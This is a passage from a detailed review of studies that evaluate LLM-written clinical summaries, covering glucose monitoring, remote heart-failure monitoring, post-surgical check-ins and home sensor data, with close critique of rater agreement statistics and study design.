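In *A case study on using a large language model*, Healey, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 two weeks of glucose readings for each of ten simulated adults with type 1 diabetes. GPT-4 had a data-analysis plugin, so it wrote a program, ran it on the readings and reported the result.

The researchers asked for ten measures per patient and compared the answers with their own calculations. GPT-4 got 96 of the 100 values right. All four errors were in the time above 180 mg/dL, where GPT-4 left out the readings over 250. For a patient with 30% of readings above 180, including 10% above 250, it would have reported 20%. The prompt contributed to the error by calling the range "level 1", a label that once covered everything above 180 but now covers only 181 to 250. A simple check would expose the mistake, since the times below, in and above range would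 add up to 90% in that example instead of 100%. GPT-4 also wrote a different program for each patient from the same prompt, so a correct answer for one patient did not guarantee one for the next.

GPT-4 then wrote five short texts about each patient, on data quality, high glucose, low glucose, variability and the main clinical concern. Two specialist trainees, one treating adults and the other children, graded the 50 texts. Before reading a text, each looked at the patient's AGP and noted how they would describe it, which should help them notice omissions. They then answered several yes-or-no questions, including whether every part of the text was true, whether anything crucial was missing and whether the text put the patient at risk.

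Each task received a score out of 10, with one point per patient. Average scores for the tasks ranged from 8 to 10 for accuracy, from 7.5 to 10 for completeness and from 9.5 to 10 for safety. The lowest completeness score, 7.5, was for the main clinical concern, which a hurried reader would probably turn to first. Some of these texts did not mention low glucose or gave too little weight to events at night.

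Only one of the seven accuracy errors that Healey and colleagues list came from a faulty program, which classed normal readings as prolonged high glucose. In three others, GPT-4 ran an unsuitable analysis, and in the remaining three it drew a conclusion that the data did not justify. For example, it called high glucose a "notable concern" for a patient who had briefly exceeded 180 mg/dL on three days. This kind of error could do harm, because a patient who takes extra insulin to correct a minor high can end up with glucose that is too low.

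Some readings stopped during a long period of high glucose, and GPT-4 did not infer, as a clinician would, that glucose had probably stayed high. Healey and colleagues treat this as a shortcoming, but a summary that presented the inference as a measurement would contain an unsupported statement. It would be safer to report the gap and the readings on either side of it.

To measure inter-rater agreement, the researchers used Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance:

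AC1 = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *e* = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

Here *p* is the share of texts on which the graders gave the same verdict, and *q* is the share of all verdicts that were favourable. Perfect agreement gives 1. The values were 0.84 for accuracy, 0.83 for completeness and 0.94 for safety.

The published safety agreement, an AC1 of 0.94, is less reassuring than it looks because the two graders never agreed that a particular text was unsafe. They raised three safety concerns, and no task averaged below 9.5 for safety. If both graders had flagged the same text, its task would have averaged 9.0 at most, so each concern must have come from one grader alone. They therefore agreed on 47 of the 50 texts (*p* = 0.94), and 97 of their 100 verdicts were "safe" (*q* = 0.97), which gives the published AC1. For the same verdicts, Cohen's kappa, a better-known statistic that estimates chance agreement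 from each grader's own rate of flagging, would be zero or slightly below, though neither statistic is wrong.

Both graders also co-wrote the paper, and they had no human-written summaries for comparison. They checked the texts against the AGP, which is itself a summary, and Healey and colleagues acknowledge that other coding errors may have gone unnoticed. The simulated readings also lacked some errors that real sensors produce, such as the false lows that can appear when a patient lies on the sensor.

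### Six specialists and 288 answers

A score of 8 out of 10 is easier to interpret if we know what a clinician's own text would have scored. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*. An ordinary program, not the LLM, computed the glucose measures. GPT-5.1 received these measures along with glucose charts, a description of the patient, and passages retrieved from guidelines and educational material.

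The 12 cases combined real glucose readings from public datasets with invented patient histories. Six senior UK diabetes clinicians, each with at least ten years' experience, answered 12 questions on each of two cases, and the LLM system answered the same 144 questions. The clinicians then rated the answers without being told who wrote them. Nobody rated their own answers, and three clinicians rated each answer, which produced 864 ratings.

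All the answers were written for patients. The questions covered topics such as food, fear of low glucose and device problems, and Guo and colleagues asked the clinicians to write as they would to a patient. A high score for empathy is therefore weak evidence of how well the system could brief a doctor.

| Quality (1 = very poor, 5 = excellent) | LLM system | Clinicians | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three |
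|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 4.40 | 3.84 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Adherence to guidelines | 4.31 | 3.82 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Actionability | 4.42 | 3.43 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Personalisation | 4.25 | 3.38 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Clarity | 4.44 | 3.73 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Empathy | 4.37 | 3.30 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Overall | 4.37 | 3.58 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The system scored higher on every quality, by 0.78 points overall (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.87). The last two columns give the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts. The rest comes from differences between raters and from chance.

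Agreement was lowest on clinical accuracy, where less than a tenth of the variation in individual scores reflected the answer itself. Averaging over several raters helps. If the ICC for one rater is *r*, the ICC for the average of *k* raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.087, three raters reach 0.22. Reaching 0.75, a level that researchers often call good, would take about 32 clinicians per answer.

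The overall comparison still holds despite this disagreement, because each average score in the table is based on 432 ratings and random differences between raters largely cancel out. But the accuracy score of a single answer is unreliable. Even careful raters can produce a low ICC. If nearly all the answers are accurate, they differ little in accuracy, and small differences in strictness between raters account for most of the variation in scores. Among the clinicians' own answers, the single-rater ICC for overall quality was only 0.05, so the raters hardly agreed on which of their colleagues' answers were better.

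The scale may have contributed to the disagreement. Guo and colleagues defined each quality but described only the two ends of the scale, so each rater had to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. An anchored scale describes every level; a 2 for completeness could mean, for example, that the text omits a reading under 54 mg/dL. *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* had three specialists rate consultation summaries in children's orthopaedics on a six-point scale that matched Swiss school grades. A familiar scale may make raters more consistent, but a school grade doesn't specify how many errors a good text may contain. The study was stronger in having the specialists listen to a recording of each consultation before rating its summaries.

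Agreement between graders also depends on the wording of the question. The two graders in the GPT-4 study answered every question yes or no. Their agreement (AC1) was 0.84 on whether every part of a text was true, but only 0.43 on whether the text was helpful to them as clinicians.

Averaging many ratings cancels out random disagreement but not a shared bias towards one source. Blinding is meant to prevent such a bias, but here it mostly failed. Guo and colleagues' preprint was titled *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, while the published title uses the more accurate "Source-Masked". When raters made a definite guess about who had written an answer, they were right 87% of the time. Length was an obvious clue, since the system's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73. Length did not explain the difference in overall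 scores, but most raters tended to give higher scores to answers they believed came from the system. Those answers may have been better, or the raters may have expected them to be.

The system would have had an advantage even with perfect blinding, because its instructions asked for clear, plain and empathetic explanations and the raters then scored clarity and empathy. The researchers also asked the clinicians for plain English and suggested 150 to 250 words per answer, but otherwise let them write as they would to a patient in routine practice. One of the clinicians who rated the system's answers had also given feedback on its tone during development. Guo and colleagues suggest that future studies give clinicians similar templates and reference material, which would show how much of the difference comes from the instructions.

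The safety ratings were almost identical for the system and the clinicians. Raters flagged a major concern in 3 of 432 ratings for each, and a minor one in 40 ratings of the system and 42 of the clinicians. They explained 23 of their flags in written comments, 20 of which were about the system. Thirteen of those 20 concerned who qualifies under National Health Service (NHS) weight criteria for GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. A developer can fix a fault like that, but could not have found it from an average accuracy score of 4.40.

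These comments were optional. Error marking makes such comments systematic by having raters highlight each faulty statement, name the type of error and judge how serious it is. This takes longer than choosing a number from 1 to 5, but it gives separate counts of omissions, unsupported statements and overreach.

Guo and colleagues also checked whether the retrieved passages supported the answers. The passages directly supported 8 of the 24 answers, covered the same general topic as 7, and had a weak connection or none to the other 9. Giving an LLM a relevant document therefore does not ensure that its answer is based on that document.

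### Who judged, and against what?

*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) makes a stronger claim with less evidence. A closed-loop system uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor to adjust an insulin pump. Sarkar trained LLMs to choose the dose and write a reason for it, and tested them on simulated patients. A separate safety program can reduce or block the dose. A "human evaluation" of 100 scenarios found that over 90% of the explanations were consistent with the sensor data and with good practice in teaching patients about diabetes.

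Sarkar does not report how many people judged the explanations, whether they were clinicians, what instructions they received or how often they agreed. The result combines two criteria, so it gives no separate rate for factual errors. The estimate is also rough because it is based on only 100 scenarios. If 91 explanations passed, the 95% confidence interval would be about 84% to 95%.

One published example shows why the judges' reference matters. The system's input includes a current glucose of 165 mg/dL, the trend label "falling" and three earlier readings, listed as 150, 130 and 200. The explanation, which the accompanying evaluation calls "outstanding", mentions a fast downward trend and suggests that the last insulin dose may have been slightly too strong.

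Sarkar does not state the order of the earlier readings. In another example, the earlier readings are listed as 180, 165 and 150, the current reading is 195 and the label is "rising", which suggests that the newest comes first. In that order, the glucose in the praised example fell from 200 to 130 and then rose to 150 and 165. If the oldest comes first, the last change was a fall from 200 to 165 and the label is correct. A judge who compared the text only with the label, and not with the readings, would have no reason to ask about their order. In either order, the remark about the insulin dose is a guess at a cause, since food and exercise also affect glucose.

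### Many texts or many raters

Two 2026 studies of speech and cognitive decline divided their clinicians' time in opposite ways. In *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech*, Cui, Wu and colleagues trained a model to classify speakers from recordings as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease, and to explain each classification. Five neurologists rated the explanations for 327 recordings, with one neurologist per recording. They could play the recording and read a transcript but did not see the correct category. The explanations averaged 4.36 out of 5 for clinical relevance and 4.71 for faithfulness to the recording.

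*AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (Xu, Kadambi and colleagues, 2026) used only ten transcripts of people describing a standard drawing of a kitchen scene. Eight speech-language pathologists read all ten, along with an assessment of each by the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their average agreement with Claude's explanations was 3.99 out of 5, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.63.

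The larger study is much more likely to find uncommon errors. An error that affects 1% of explanations has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 327 texts, but only a 10% chance in ten texts. However, Cui and colleagues used one neurologist per recording, so they could not calculate agreement between neurologists. If one of the five was lenient, that neurologist's recordings would score higher even if the explanations were no better.

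Xu and colleagues could see where pathologists disagreed with Claude and why. Several objected that Claude treated a failure to mention the characters' thoughts as a sign of impairment, although nobody had asked the speakers about thoughts. Others found it too harsh on informal words such as "outta". Average agreement was lower for the six speakers with Alzheimer's disease (3.80), where Claude had more to explain, than for the four healthy speakers (4.29). The pathologists also knew each speaker's diagnosis and score on a cognitive test, which could have made explanations consistent with those results seem more convincing. The ratings therefore can't show whether Claude's reasons would help someone reach a diagnosis.

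Explanations can also score well for faithfulness even when many of the conclusions they support are false. In one failure that Cui and colleagues describe, a speaker in the Alzheimer's group mistook a boy on a stool in the same kitchen drawing for a grandmother handing something to her son. The model quoted this mistake accurately but wrongly treated it as evidence of rich description, and classified the speaker as healthy. Nearly two-thirds of the rated recordings came from four speaking tasks on which the model chose the right category only 54% to 63% of the time.

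A reasonable compromise would be for one clinician to rate every text and a second to rate a random sample independently. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of LLM-written medical summaries, has stricter requirements: at least two independent experts per review and a statistical justification for the number of experts. These requirements are also useful for judging smaller expert checks, such as the one for X-BCD, a system that describes changes in daily routine at home.

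### A validated form, and LLM judges

Scores from these studies are hard to compare because each research group wrote its own questions. PDSQI-9, which Croxford and colleagues published in 2025, is a standard form for rating LLM summaries of patient records. Its nine items cover whether a summary cites its sources, is accurate, thorough, useful, well organised, comprehensible and succinct, synthesises the information, and avoids stigmatising language. In the validation study, seven physicians rated 779 summaries and reached an ICC of about 0.87. That is far higher than the figures in the glucose study, but the two are not directly comparable because the validation study included summaries from both strong and weak LLMs, and raters agree more easily when texts differ widely in quality.

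*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* then tested whether LLM judges could fill in the form. It compared scores from models including GPT-4o and o3-mini with physicians' scores on 200 summaries, split into sets of 160 and 40. The best judge, o3-mini, reached an ICC of about 0.82 with the physicians. Reiter finds that many researchers skip this kind of check. The result supports using o3-mini to score similar summaries, but a judge can agree well with physicians on average and still miss a rare, serious omission. The result also does not apply to other models, texts or questions, such as the clarity score that an LLM gave to daily summaries in dementia care.

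PDSQI-9 would need additions for sensor data. A physician can't verify a time in range by reading 4,032 numbers the way they can check a statement against a clinical note, so a program should verify the figures before anyone rates the text. The form has no separate items for whether the summary covers the right period, reports gaps in the data or presents a sensor fault as a change in the patient. Its thoroughness item relies on the rater to notice omissions, but a glucose summary can be compared with a list of events, such as every low under 54 mg/dL and its starting time. The synthesis item needs particular care because it rewards connecting findings, and a glucose summary could score higher by supplying a cause that the sensor did not record.

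## Remote monitoring of outpatients: what clinicians need from a summary

Staff at a remote monitoring service may follow hundreds of people at home and have to decide every day which ones to phone, whereas a diabetes clinician reading a glucose summary usually has one patient in mind. Patients send in their weight, blood pressure, oxygen saturation or answers to symptom questions, and software flags the readings that cross a limit.

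Several large trials have tested remote monitoring in heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can build up. Sudden weight gain can be an early sign that the condition is worsening. None of the trials used generated text, but they show what a summary would have to improve on.

### Three heart-failure trials

In the Tele-HF trial (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010, *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure*), monitored patients phoned an automated line every day and entered their weight and symptoms on the keypad. Certain preset answers raised a flag. Staff at 33 US cardiology practices checked the flags on weekdays. They had to contact every flagged patient and record what action they took. The monitored patients did no better than those with usual care.

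*Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients* (Ong, Romano and colleagues, 2016) describes the BEAT-HF trial, which was designed to fix some of Tele-HF's weaknesses. Scales and blood-pressure monitors sent their readings automatically. Call-centre nurses, who could see each patient's history and medication, made regular coaching calls and also phoned when a reading crossed a threshold. The programme made no difference to readmissions either.

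*Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2018) reports a German trial with a better result. According to the German Centre for Cardiovascular Research (DZHK, 2018), all the patients had been in hospital with heart failure within the past year, and none had major depression. Doctors at a telemedical centre supported them 24 hours a day. The cardiology site CRTonline gives the hazard ratio for death as 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96), a 30% reduction.

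| Trial | Patients | Who responded to readings | Main result, monitoring against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF | 1,653 | The patient's cardiology practice, on weekdays | 52.3% against 51.5% died or returned to hospital within 180 days |
| BEAT-HF | 1,437 | Call-centre nurses | 50.8% against 49.2% returned to hospital within 180 days |
| TIM-HF2 | 1,571 | A physician-led centre, at any hour | 17.8 against 24.2 days a year lost to death or unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays |

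Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) argue that Tele-HF and BEAT-HF failed because staff received too many readings, without context or a planned response. Their paper, *From Days to Minutes*, presents Sentinel, an LLM system for grading home readings.

The numbers support only part of that argument. Tele-HF produced 29,163 flags, or about 880 per practice, in a trial that recruited from 2006 to 2009. That is roughly one flag per practice every working day, which is not many. But the average practice monitored only 25 trial patients, and the problem would appear at a larger scale. At the same rate per patient, a service with 1,000 patients would have about 270 flags to deal with each working day.

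BEAT-HF's nurses had the patients' records and a protocol to follow, so lack of context can't explain the trial's result. Ong and colleagues suggest instead that changes in weight and symptoms may not give enough warning that heart failure is getting worse. If so, a better summary of the same readings would not have helped much. Many readings also never arrived. In Tele-HF, 14% of the monitored patients never phoned the system, and among those who did, the share phoning at least three times a week fell from 90% to 55% over six months.

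The case for a planned response rests mainly on TIM-HF2. The Hospitalist reports that the trial's staff did more than passively monitor the data that patients sent in. The earlier TIM-HF trial also had a 24-hour centre with heart-failure specialists, but its result was neutral, according to *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*, a review of the German programme. TIM-HF2 selected patients differently, which may explain part of its success. NIHR's *Telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*, a British commentary, adds that TIM-HF2 gave little detail about usual care and that such a service is likely to be expensive. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a review of 32 trials with 13,294 patients, found inconsistent effects on deaths and on readmissions for heart failure.

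A flagged reading can therefore help a patient only if the measurement gives real warning and someone who can change the treatment sees it in time. A written summary can help that person see the problem sooner, but it can't make up for a measurement that gives little warning or for having no one on duty at night.

### RECOVER: staff decide what they want to see

In *RECOVER*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) designed an LLM-based system to monitor patients who have gone home after gastrointestinal cancer surgery. Complications such as sepsis or a leak at the surgical join can be fatal and are hard to predict.

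Three doctors and two patient coordinators helped design the system in seven half-hour video sessions over two months. The researchers brought drafts for them to criticise, including mock-ups of a dashboard and conversations between a GPT-4 chatbot and an invented patient. The chatbot's instructions went through nine major revisions. The researchers also interviewed five patients, who mostly wanted quick answers from their care team.

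In the finished system, a smart speaker talks with the patient. One software module extracts the answers, another summarises them, and the results appear on the dashboard. Staff wanted a daily check-in but worried that a long one would tire patients, so they settled on 13 questions. They gave each question a fixed colour.

| Colour | What the question asks about |
|---|---|
| Red (most severe) | Difficulty breathing; fever or chills; black, tar-like stools; sharply increasing or unbearable pain; reduced consciousness; new leg pain or swelling |
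| Yellow (moderate) | Wound problems; persistent constipation, nausea or vomiting; persistent diarrhoea; being unable to tolerate food or drink |
| Blue (least severe) | Reduced ability to do daily activities; feeling down or depressed |
| Purple (no grade) | Anything else the patient wants to mention |

The colour depends on the symptom, not on how bad the patient thinks it is. Someone who rates their shortness of breath as 1 out of 10 still gets a red mark, because the staff had met stoical patients who called serious breathlessness manageable. The precaution is sensible, but a patient who was already short of breath before the operation could be marked red every morning, and staff would soon learn to ignore the mark. The purple category has the opposite weakness, because it gives no priority to a dangerous symptom that is not on the list.

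Staff wanted the dashboard to give them a "snapshot" of each patient's answers, with one coloured dot per question and a small meter for answers on a ten-point scale. They asked for a patient list in order of risk and for the LLM's summary in bullet points. One doctor wanted each dot to link to the part of the conversation it was based on. Staff also wanted to be able to change a severity level by hand once they had acted on it.

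They objected most strongly to the chatbot's interpretations. In one test conversation, it told the patient that more frequent bowel movements were due to eating more and not necessarily a cause for concern. A coordinator called this "scary". Such overreach is particularly risky because it reassures the patient about what might be a complication. Yang and colleagues responded with a list of allowed and forbidden types of reply.

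Four clinical staff and five patients then tried the system in clinical scenarios. They found it usable, and staff thought it would make their work more efficient. A pilot of this size can reveal common faults, but even a problem that affects a quarter of staff has a 32% chance of affecting none of the four. It can't show whether staff would notice a leak or an infection sooner than they would with phone calls.

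### Summaries beside charts

Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, watched health professionals use summaries in a realistic task, whereas RECOVER's staff described what they wanted. The 16 participants worked in cardiac rehabilitation and exercise counselling. Each reviewed six invented patients at risk of cardiovascular disease, with a year of synthetic data on exercise, sitting time, blood pressure and sleep. They had only charts for three patients, and the same charts plus LLM-written bullet points for the other three. They spent about five to seven minutes on each patient and adjusted a draft exercise plan.

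Fifteen of the 16 participants said the summaries were valuable, but workload and confidence scores differed little with and without them. Average workload on a standard 100-point questionnaire was 24.5 with summaries and 27.4 without, a difference that was not significant. Average confidence in the finished plan was 4.38 out of 5 with summaries and 4.27 without. The participants may have needed little help, since they were good at reading charts and had no strict time limit, or the summaries may have been pleasant to have but not very useful. The researchers asked for participants' opinions of their exercise plans but did not score the plans, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

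The summaries did change how participants worked. Many read the text first and then looked at particular charts to confirm it, which one said saved them from "making a summary in my head". Such checks can catch a wrong number but not an omission, as was also true of the summaries of cancer patients' histories. One participant said they might skip the raw data altogether when using the study's other tool, a chatbot for questions about the data.

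Participants trusted the summaries fairly well, at 4.27 out of 5, and those who trusted them more were also more confident in their plans. Several worried about this link. One found that a summary had assigned a stage of high blood pressure to a patient whose readings did not reach the cut-off. Another wanted to click on a sentence to see the matching data, and a third wanted the text labelled as AI-written.

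Pakianathan and colleagues later checked the LLM's arithmetic in 35 summaries. Its averages differed from the true ones by a mean of 3.96% but a median of only 0.47%, so most were nearly exact and a few must have been well off. The check covered only averages and ranges, so it would not have caught the wrong blood-pressure stage, a classification error, or shown whether a summary had left out an important week.

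Participants disagreed about how much a summary should interpret. Some wanted it to point out relationships, for example that a patient's blood pressure was worse in a week with less exercise. Another trusted AI with descriptive statistics but said, "for correlations, I would probably not ask AI". The more cautious view is more convincing, because four measures over a year offer many chances for two of them to move together by coincidence, and a fluent sentence can make that sound like cause and effect. A summary could safely report both changes with their dates and let the clinician judge whether they are linked.

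### Sentinel: an agent that looks up the record

A clinician can't interpret a weight of 72.05 kg without the patient's earlier weights. The US company AnsibleHealth developed Sentinel, an LLM agent, for its own monitoring service. As an agent, the model can decide to use tools and act on the results. Sentinel runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and has 21 tools, most of them for searching patient records. In the evaluation by Kim and colleagues, it always looked up the patient's demographics, diagnoses, medication, recent care and earlier readings. It searched further when a case seemed serious, making about 14 tool calls for an emergency and about 9 for a reading that needed no action.

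The agent gives each reading one of four grades: emergency (contact within an hour), urgent (within 24 hours), monitor (review within 14 days), or not an issue. It also writes an explanation for each grade.

The main test used 500 readings of blood pressure, oxygen saturation and weight from 340 patients, whose average age was 70. Three physicians and three nurse practitioners graded the readings, with three of the six grading each one. At least two of the three agreed on 467 readings, and their majority vote became the reference.

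| System | Emergency and urgent readings caught | Other readings correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 92 of 104 (88.5%) | 311 of 363 (85.7%) |
| Fixed thresholds | 102 of 104 (98.1%) | 215 of 363 (59.2%) |
| Patient's own 30-day average | 19 of 104 (18.3%) | 341 of 363 (93.9%) |

The agent identified 23 of the 24 cases that a majority of clinicians graded as emergencies, a sensitivity of 95.8%. With only 24 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to nearly 100%. The agent also graded 33 other cases as emergencies, so the majority agreed with 41% of its 56 emergency grades.

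The agent graded a third of the 500 readings as urgent or emergency, but only a tenth of a separate sample of 100. At those rates, the workload for a service with 1,000 readings a day could range from about 100 to 330 alerts, each with a written explanation.

### What the leave-one-out comparison measures

Kim and colleagues also compared the agent with individual clinicians. They left out one clinician at a time and, whenever the other two agreed, used their verdict as the reference for both the left-out clinician and the agent. On emergencies, the agent matched the reference 39 out of 40 times (97.5%), and the clinicians as a group matched it 24 out of 40 times (60.0%).

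These 40 comparisons come from the same 24 emergencies as before. Let *u* be the number on which all three clinicians agreed and *s* the number on which only two did. A unanimous emergency gives three comparisons, because any clinician can be left out and the other two still agree. A split one gives a single comparison, with the dissenter left out. So

*u* + *s* = 24 and 3*u* + *s* = 40,

which gives *u* = 8 and *s* = 16. In the unanimous cases, the clinician left out always matches the other two, for 24 hits. In the split cases, the clinician left out never does, for 16 misses. The clinicians' 60% is therefore a measure of how often they agreed with each other about emergencies. It would be 60% for any panel that split in this way, even if every dissenter was right.

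The agent's 97.5% is likewise its earlier result with the eight unanimous cases counted three times. The comparison also shows that the agent agreed with the majority on 15 of the 16 split emergencies. This is a good result, but the agent called emergencies more than twice as often as the majority did, which would lead any rater to miss fewer of them.

The clinicians also differed in how they used the grades. One nurse practitioner matched only 1 of 8 emergencies but 20 of 21 readings when emergency and urgent were counted together, so this clinician mostly chose "urgent" where others chose "emergency". The agent matched 19 of those 21 readings, so the paper's claim that the agent outperformed every clinician on both measures is wrong by its own figures.

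The agent and the clinicians also had different tasks. The agent could search the record freely, while the clinicians saw a prepared page with a 30-day chart, diagnoses, hospital stays, notes and call summaries. The clinicians had unlimited time but spent a median of only 7 to 28 seconds per reading, depending on the clinician. A nurse who expects to phone the patient afterwards might review the page more carefully.

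All the authors, including the six clinicians, work for AnsibleHealth, which paid for the study. The clinicians graded without seeing the agent's grades, which limits the scope for favouritism. Still, the company's staff built the system, supplied the reference and wrote up the result.

### The grade was scored, the reasons were not

Nobody scored the agent's written explanations for accuracy or completeness. The 95.8% figure applies only to its grades, and an agent can give the right grade with an explanation that contains a wrong number or an invented cause.

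In one published case, an 87-year-old woman with swollen legs, who was taking a diuretic to remove fluid, had left hospital the day before the reading. Her weight had risen from between 66.75 and 68.8 kg to between 72.05 and 72.7 kg. Most of the clinicians graded the reading "not an issue". The agent graded it urgent, and two physicians who later reviewed the case thought it was urgent or worse.

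The agent was very probably right to escalate. But in its reasons it gave the gain as 11.6 to 13.1 pounds (5.3 to 5.9 kg), or 8% to 9% of her body weight, which is correct only if measured from the lowest weight in her usual range. Measured from the highest, the gain was 3.3 to 3.9 kg, or 5% to 6%. Either gain is alarming over two days, and the grade would probably be the same. In a borderline case, however, the starting point could determine whether a clinician calls the patient.

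The later review has a similar gap. Two physicians re-graded the 17 readings that the agent had graded at least two levels above the majority. They supported the agent in 88% and 94% of cases, but these figures include cases where they chose a grade between the majority's and the agent's. One physician graded at least as high as the agent in 7 of the 17 cases and the other in 11. Both could read the agent's full reasoning before grading. That reasoning may have drawn their attention to facts the first panel had missed, or it may simply have persuaded them. The review can't distinguish these explanations because no physicians re-graded the cases without seeing the reasoning. Nobody reviewed the 38 readings that the agent had graded lower than the majority.

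### When the clinicians disagree

On average, any two of the six clinicians gave a reading the same grade 59.7% of the time, and all three agreed on 42.8% of readings. When they graded 20 readings a second time, the least consistent physician repeated the same grade on 11 and the most consistent nurse practitioner on 19. These percentages lack the correction for chance that the glucose studies used.

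The agent agreed with individual clinicians 62.1% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. This is decent evidence that it grades much as another clinician would. The comparison can't show whether it grades better than clinicians, because their opinions are the reference, so every disagreement counts as an error even when the agent is right.

A majority vote helps with some of this. If three clinicians each judge a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. But three people who spend a few seconds on the same prepared page tend to overlook the same things. The woman with the rising weight seems to be an example. Leaving out the 33 readings on which all three clinicians chose different grades also removes the hardest cases from the test.

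Clinicians disagree partly about the facts and partly about how cautious to be. Two nurses may both know that a patient has gained 4 kg since Tuesday and still differ on whether to phone today or tomorrow. It therefore makes sense to evaluate a written summary in two steps. An evaluator can first check it against a list of facts relevant to the decision, such as the weight gain, the discharge date and the diuretic. Clinicians can then grade how urgent they consider those facts, and the evaluator can report the spread of grades instead of only the majority grade.

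No panel can determine whether patients benefit. Kim and colleagues plan to compare patients monitored by Sentinel with earlier patients, but a randomised trial would be much more convincing, as the history of telemonitoring shows. A review of mostly smaller studies had concluded that telemonitoring of heart-failure patients cut deaths from any cause by 44%. Chaudhry and colleagues then published the Tele-HF results, which showed no significant difference. Of the monitored patients, 11.1% died, compared with 11.4% of those with usual care.

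### What a useful summary would contain

For the woman with the rising weight, a summary that follows what staff asked for in these studies might be:

> The patient needs urgent contact, within 24 hours. Weight is 72.1 kg, up from 66.8–68.8 kg, and oxygen saturation is 90%, down from the usual 92–96%. The patient left hospital yesterday and takes a diuretic. The cause has not been established.

Sentinel's evaluation shows that comparing each reading with the patient's own usual range is necessary but not enough. A rule that relied only on each patient's past 30 days missed 82% of the readings that clinicians considered urgent or worse, mainly because it treated values that had been bad for a month as normal. It also never flagged a reading when the patient had fewer than ten earlier ones. If a patient's blood pressure is always 190, the summary should therefore report both that this is usual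 for the patient and that it is dangerously high.

The discharge and the diuretic change how a clinician should interpret the weight. A sensible rule is to include a fact from the record only if it could change the clinician's response. The summary can leave out her age and other diagnoses, which the clinician can easily look up.

The summary gives the patient's priority first because the reader is choosing among patients. RECOVER's staff wanted their list in order of risk for the same reason. The drawback is that readers may accept the priority before they have looked at the evidence. A priority written as a response time, such as "within 24 hours", is at least easier to question than one shown as a red dot.

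Each number should link to its source, as participants in both design studies asked. A link from "66.8–68.8 kg" to the chart would let a nurse see where the range comes from and judge the size of the weight gain. Because the link would not reveal an event that the summary leaves out, the page also needs a chart that is visible without a click, or a list of what the software checked and found unchanged.

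Sentinel's clinicians spent 7 to 28 seconds on a reading, enough time for an adult who reads 240 words a minute to read 28 to 112 words. The example above has about 30 words. The agent's published reasons for one blood-pressure emergency are far longer, in numbered points with headings such as "OMINOUS HEMODYNAMIC PATTERN". These reasons belong behind a link, and the capital letters and the word "ominous" could be cut, since they add alarm but no data.

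These requirements come mostly from what clinicians said they wanted, which may not be what helps them decide well. In the newborn-care experiments, staff preferred the graphs that led them to worse choices. A cheap way to test many of these requirements would be to give clinicians the same readings with and without one item, such as the grade or the personal range, and compare which patients they decide to phone.

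## Changes in daily routine at home: the X-BCD system

Neurologists who follow people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) look for changes that take months, whereas a nurse at a remote monitoring service decides within hours whether to phone a patient. People with MCI have more trouble with memory or thinking than their age explains but can still manage everyday life. The condition may lead to dementia or stay stable. Small changes in how a person cooks, sleeps or moves around can appear up to ten years before a dementia diagnosis, but a neurologist who sees the patient briefly twice a year can easily miss them.

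X-BCD (Civitarese and Bettini, 2026) searches home sensor data for lasting changes in daily routine and describes them to clinicians in a few short paragraphs. It uses conventional statistics to determine what has changed, and an LLM then describes and interprets the result.

### Seventeen homes in Milan

The data come from SERENADE, a study by the university and the Policlinico, a major hospital in the city. Civitarese, Fiori and colleagues (2025) describe the set-up in *The SERENADE project*. Participants had to live alone, and only about 30% of those invited agreed to have sensors in their homes. Nineteen took part, and the researchers excluded two.

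Of the remaining 17, eight had MCI caused by a neurodegenerative disease, and their clinicians expected them to progress towards dementia fairly quickly. The other nine had MCI with a different cause and were expected to decline more slowly. Clinicians assigned people to these groups before data collection, using brain scans and neuropsychological tests. The sensors then recorded each person for 12 to 30 months.

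| Sensor | What X-BCD analyses |
|---|---|
| Mat under the mattress | Sleep stages; length and interruptions of sleep; times of going to bed and waking |
| Smartwatch | Steps and stairs; intensity of activity |
| Temperature sensor above the gas hob | Cooking |

X-BCD analyses each of these six aspects of behaviour separately. Nobody recorded when a patient's habits changed, so Civitarese and Bettini could not measure how many real changes the system finds or how many of its findings are false alarms. They could only check whether its descriptions match the sensor data and make sense to clinicians.

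### Finding the date of a change

X-BCD first condenses each day into a few numbers, such as total sleep, the number of awakenings or the minutes of cooking in the morning. It represents clock times as points on a 24-hour circle, so that 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. are close together even though the numbers 23 and 1 are far apart. It also rescales every feature to a standard deviation of 1, so that total sleep, measured in seconds, doesn't outweigh the number of awakenings, which is only two or three a night.

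The next stage is change-point detection, which divides the record into periods of fairly constant behaviour. X-BCD chooses the number of change points, *m*, and their dates so as to minimise

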